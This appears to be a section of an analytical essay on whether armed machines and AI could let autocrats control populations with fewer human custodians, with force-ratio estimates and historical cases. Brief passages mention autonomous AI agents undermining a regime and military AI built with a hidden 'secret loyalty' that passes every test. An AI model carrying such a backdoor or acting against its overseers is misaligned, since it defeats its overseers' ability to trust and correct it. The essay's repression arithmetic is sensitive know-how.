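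*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term. Strong states have relied on loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which a machine can only simulate, and autonomous AI agents might break the law or undermine the regime. AI would also put many citizens out of work and leave them discontented. The point about loyalty is weak, because a ruler needs only obedience from a machine. The risk of losing control of AI agents is more serious, and discontented citizens without jobs would have time to protest.

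Machines also need maintenance. In the forum discussion *It would allow a small number of people to concentrate*, a sceptic points out that even a robot that kills without orders needs people to load, fuel and launch it, and someone has to convince those people to do it. Ukraine's robot at the road junction needed a service crew every two days. But a mechanic who charges batteries at a depot may not know where the robot will go next, and never sees the people it shoots. He could refuse, but he has less reason to than a soldier facing a crowd.

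### Four things a ruler may want

A ruler may want to survive a revolt, prevent organised opposition, extract taxes and labour, or govern daily life. These aims need very different amounts of custody.

| Aim | How much custody it needs | If the ruler no longer needs people's work |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving a revolt | Little in the first days | Killing or confining people costs him less |
| Preventing organised opposition | A good deal, unless he kills suspects | Killing suspects costs him less |
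| Extracting taxes and labour | Some for taxes, much for forced labour | He has little reason to pursue this aim |
| Governing daily life | The most | He can neglect it, at some risk |

To survive a revolt, a ruler mainly has to scatter crowds and keep them away from a few buildings for several days. Armed machines may soon be able to do this in many countries, as they might have in Dhaka had they been available, but the ruler would later need to hold people in custody.

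To prevent organised opposition, a ruler has to find the organisers early and stop them from working together. Arrest has advantages over killing, because a prisoner can name others and the ruler can release him as a concession. Still, the ruler could use small drones to kill suspects instead. He would lose the information, make martyrs and have no way to correct a mistake, but he would not need prisons.

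Taxes need fewer enforcers than they once did. If most wages pass through banks, the state can take its share before the worker is paid, and clerks or software can freeze the account of anyone who owes money. But *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that even basic functions such as tax collection rely on widespread voluntary compliance, at least in democracies. People who resent a tax can earn less or switch to cash or barter, and then someone has to search shops and seize goods.

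Labour is harder to extract by force. Armed machines could drive people to a factory and shoot those who leave, which might be enough for breaking stones. It would work badly for nurses or electricians, whose mistakes are hard to tell from sabotage. Forced labour also turns the workplace into a prison, with the guarding, searching and medical care that prisons need.

*Governing daily life* requires the most custody, because most police work has nothing to do with rebellion. Officers separate fighting neighbours, pick up drunks and look for lost children. An autocrat could neglect this work and still stay in power, but in time people would look for protection elsewhere, and whoever provided it could become a rival. Haiti's gangs, for example, rule districts that the police left years ago.

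### When the ruler no longer needs people's work

Citizens have some protection even from a ruler who cares nothing for them if he depends on their work. If he kills workers or keeps them indoors for a month, he loses what they would have produced. A ruler who doesn't need their work could keep them indoors for much longer, let in only as much food as he chose and treat anyone outdoors as an enemy, and machines could already do much of this enforcement.

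Oil states are a partial precedent. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how "rentier states", which live on revenue from resources rather than taxes, depend less on their citizens and use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Davidson and colleagues expect taxes on AI companies to have a similar effect. Oil money has made the rulers of rentier states less accountable, but they still rely on police and soldiers, and many spend heavily on their citizens.

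A fully automated economy would probably free rulers from depending on either workers or custodians. A robot that can replace a nurse, a plumber and a mechanic is dexterous enough to do much of what an arrest requires. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At that price a ruler could afford a robot guard for every few prisoners. Arresting someone who fights back is harder than most jobs, so for some years machines might do nearly all the work while people still made the arrests. Even so, rulers would tend to stop needing workers and custodians at around the same time.

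A ruler with oil or minerals could stop needing most of his people's labour much sooner, while robots still can't make arrests. He would need human custodians only if he wanted to govern people rather than contain them. He might still want to govern them for reasons such as pride, religion, trade or fear of foreign intervention.

Automation would also create new weaknesses. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum essay, suggests that governments may find mass protests easy to ignore, while a single hacker or saboteur can still disrupt a large system. A regime that depends on a few mines, power stations and data centres has to protect them. Guns and fences can keep strangers out, but the regime would still have to admit technicians, who would be the people most able to do damage.

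### Four ways around a shortage of custodians

Until robots can make arrests, a ruler who lacks reliable custodians has a few alternatives, each of which depends on somebody's cooperation.

The ruler could govern by *terror alone*, killing or wounding anyone who disobeys. By the deterrence condition, this works if the machines can identify who is disobeying, which is easy with a curfew and very hard with a secret meeting. Where people have nobody else to turn to, as in Kalyvas's account of Argentina, terror may make them passive. But power station workers who strike by staying at home obey the curfew while defying the order to work, and shooting them won't restart the station. Those workers could refuse, and so could the operators of the weapons or, if the weapons are autonomous, the officers who set their rules and the crews who maintain them.

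The machines might also refuse orders. Davidson and colleagues want military AI to reject some orders even when a leader insists they are legal. They acknowledge that people may not trust AI to make such judgements, and that today's military systems follow instructions. Refusals would be little obstacle to a ruler who could retrain or replace the AI, but might be a greater one to a ruler who rented it from a foreign company.

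*Informants and militias* cost less than professional police. Informants only report people, whereas militias can arrest them and often know the neighbourhood. But militiamen are still human enforcers, so a ruler who uses them has only passed the work to people he pays, trains and watches less. When Bangladesh's governing party used its student wing this way, the police had to step in. Militiamen may be good at beating people up but much worse at guarding prisoners every night for a year. They can refuse by staying at home, and an armed militia can change sides. Informants can keep quiet, or denounce someone innocent to settle a private score.

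*Remote operators* are people who make the decisions for robots on the scene. A reader's comment below Roff's post describes how this could weaken refusal. Operators could work unarmed in a few buildings, where a small number of armed loyalists could watch them, and the system would record everything each of them did. They would be in no danger, so they could use less lethal force and cause fewer of the deaths that bring more people into the streets, as Abu Sayed's death did in Bangladesh.

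Remote operation would also let a ruler manage with fewer enforcers, because he could redeploy them faster. A policeman in a quiet town may need hours to reach a riot in the capital, while an operator could switch to a robot already there in seconds. The ruler could even hire operators abroad who have no relatives in the country and will never meet anyone who does. They could still refuse, individually or by striking together, and their own government could order them to stop. Anyone able to jam the signal or cut the connection could also stop them. The main obstacle for now is that robots lack hands capable of tasks such as handcuffing someone.

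Finally, a ruler could keep *a small loyal corps backed by machines*. The machines would watch, patrol and threaten, and the corps would do only the work that needs human hands. Its members could refuse orders, and so could the people who run the machines. Whether this is practical depends on how small the corps could be.

### A worked example for ten million people

Military planners have tried for decades to work out how many enforcers it takes to control a population. Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, argued that the answer depends on the number of inhabitants rather than the number of rebels, because most of the force protects and controls ordinary people. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* likewise finds that population-centred strategies require a larger force than enemy-centred ones.

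Quinlivan's force ratios vary roughly ninefold. The United States had 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people, and the American constabulary in occupied Germany had about the same ratio. India used 5.7 per 1,000 against Sikh militants in Punjab, in a campaign that critics said involved hundreds of disappearances and summary executions. Britain used about 20 per 1,000 in both Northern Ireland and Malaya. In Malaya in 1952, more than 111,000 full-time soldiers and police controlled 5.5 million people.

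Twenty per 1,000 later became a popular guideline, although Quinlivan had called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive". According to the foreword to McGrath's *Troop Density*, the figure rests on "some questionable assumptions". Small Wars Journal reports that the 2013 and 2014 revisions of American counterinsurgency manuals removed any such benchmark. One statistical estimate gives counterinsurgents a 50 per cent chance of success with 16 troops per 1,000 people and a 75 per cent chance with 40, which implies that the odds improve gradually rather than at a fixed threshold. In the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016), a US Army analysis of 42 cases gives a minimum of 2.8 soldiers per 1,000, rising with the level of violence.

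A range is therefore safer than a single number. The table applies three of these ratios to a country of 10 million people. It also rests on assumptions chosen only for illustration:

- *Patrol*, meaning moving around and keeping watch, takes 50 per cent of the enforcers' work.
- *Deterrence*, meaning armed units on standby and guards outside important buildings, takes 20 per cent.
- *Custody*, meaning stops, searches, arrests and guarding prisoners, takes 30 per cent.
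- Machines take over all the patrol and deterrence, and need one operator or technician for every ten enforcers they replace.

| Starting ratio | Enforcers without machines | Custodians who remain | Custodians plus machine crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per 1,000 (Malaya, Northern Ireland) | 200,000 | 60,000 | 74,000 |
| 5.7 per 1,000 (Punjab) | 57,000 | 17,100 | About 21,100 |
| 2.8 per 1,000 (US Army minimum) | 28,000 | 8,400 | About 10,400 |

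On these assumptions, machines cut the number of people needed by 63 per cent. The ruler at the top of the table would need 30,000 custodians instead of 60,000 if custody took only 15 per cent of the work, and 90,000 if it took 45 per cent. The assumed crews may be too small, because Khartiia's assault near Lyptsi took about three people for every machine. Patrolling a city with self-driving robots should take far fewer, though.

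The calculation also treats the three kinds of work as separable, which they often aren't. A constable on patrol who sees a fight can break it up, while a robot has to call someone, who then needs time to get there. Patrols also gather information. Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson argued in 2009 that mechanised armies do worse against insurgents because they have less contact with civilians, though researchers still disagree about this. The ratios come mostly from armed conflicts, so a ruler facing unarmed people might need fewer enforcers than the table suggests.

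The remaining custodians could struggle in a crisis. If 1 per cent of the population defied the regime and each arrest took two officers four hours, arresting all 100,000 would take 800,000 officer-hours. A corps of 60,000 could do that in less than two days and one of 8,400 in about twelve, but only if officers stopped guarding existing prisoners and nobody resisted or hid. Guarding the 100,000 new prisoners at Singapore's staffing ratio would then take 22,000 officers, more than twice the entire smaller corps. A small corps can therefore deal with a population that mostly obeys, while machines deter the rest. If many people stop obeying at once, the ruler has to kill people, confine them to their homes or give in.

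### Would a small corps be easier to keep loyal?

A smaller force would in some ways be easier to keep loyal. A ruler who needs 74,000 people instead of 200,000 can reject more applicants. If he kept the same wage bill and somebody else paid for the machines, he could pay each of them 2.7 times as much. He could also recruit outsiders. *The Deepest Check to Despotism* (Jordan, 2014) calls the conscience of a nation's soldiers the deepest check on a despot and describes how rulers have avoided it by hiring guards of another ethnicity or religion. The French kings had Swiss Guards, the Ottoman sultans had Janissaries, and the Ayyubid rulers had Mamluks.

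These guards' distance from the population made them readier to use force against it, but some turned on their rulers. The Swiss Guards stayed loyal in August 1792, and most of those defending the royal palace in Paris died without saving the monarchy. In Egypt, the Mamluks killed the Ayyubid sultan in 1250 and took power themselves. The Janissaries deposed and murdered Osman II in 1622, amid reports that he planned to replace them with a new army.

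A smaller corps also gives each member more leverage. If 6,000 enforcers desert, the ruler loses 3 per cent of a force of 200,000 but 10 per cent of a corps of 60,000 custodians, whom he can't replace with machines. The custodians could demand more money or a say in whom they arrest. A small group can more easily agree on such demands in secret, though the ruler can also spy on it more easily.

Whether the custodians could overthrow the ruler depends on who controls the weapons. In the example, they carry batons, keys and perhaps pistols, while machines do the patrolling and deterring. If the custodians went on strike, arrests would stop, prisons might become chaotic, and the country would be very hard to govern, but the armed drones could still protect the palace and prevent a takeover.

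The ruler would have fewer ordinary soldiers to fear but more reason to fear the people who run the armed machines, particularly a handful of engineers. About 4,000 people run the machines in the middle row of the table, and only a few of them would have access to the software that commands the weapons. Davidson and colleagues describe how someone could hack military AI, or build a secret loyalty into it that passes every test. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on the political scientist Milan Svolik's work on why rulers both need and fear their coercive institutions, and argues that AI strengthens the state while making the ruler dependent on agents and providers.

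Rulers have traditionally dealt with this by counterbalancing, or dividing armed force among rivals so that no one commander can seize power. A ruler could give one drone fleet to the army, another to the police and a third to his own guard. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* warns that the digital version helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Three fleets that run the same company's software might all stop or change sides at once. Fleets from different suppliers would be safer, but each would need its own trusted engineers.

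He would also have to survive the transition to a robot army. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) observes that dictators who split up their security forces run a significant risk of military retaliation, and that timing is essential. A robot army threatens soldiers' jobs and influence even more than a rival unit does. The existing army would see the machines arriving, probably over several years, and for most of that time it would still be strong enough to remove him.
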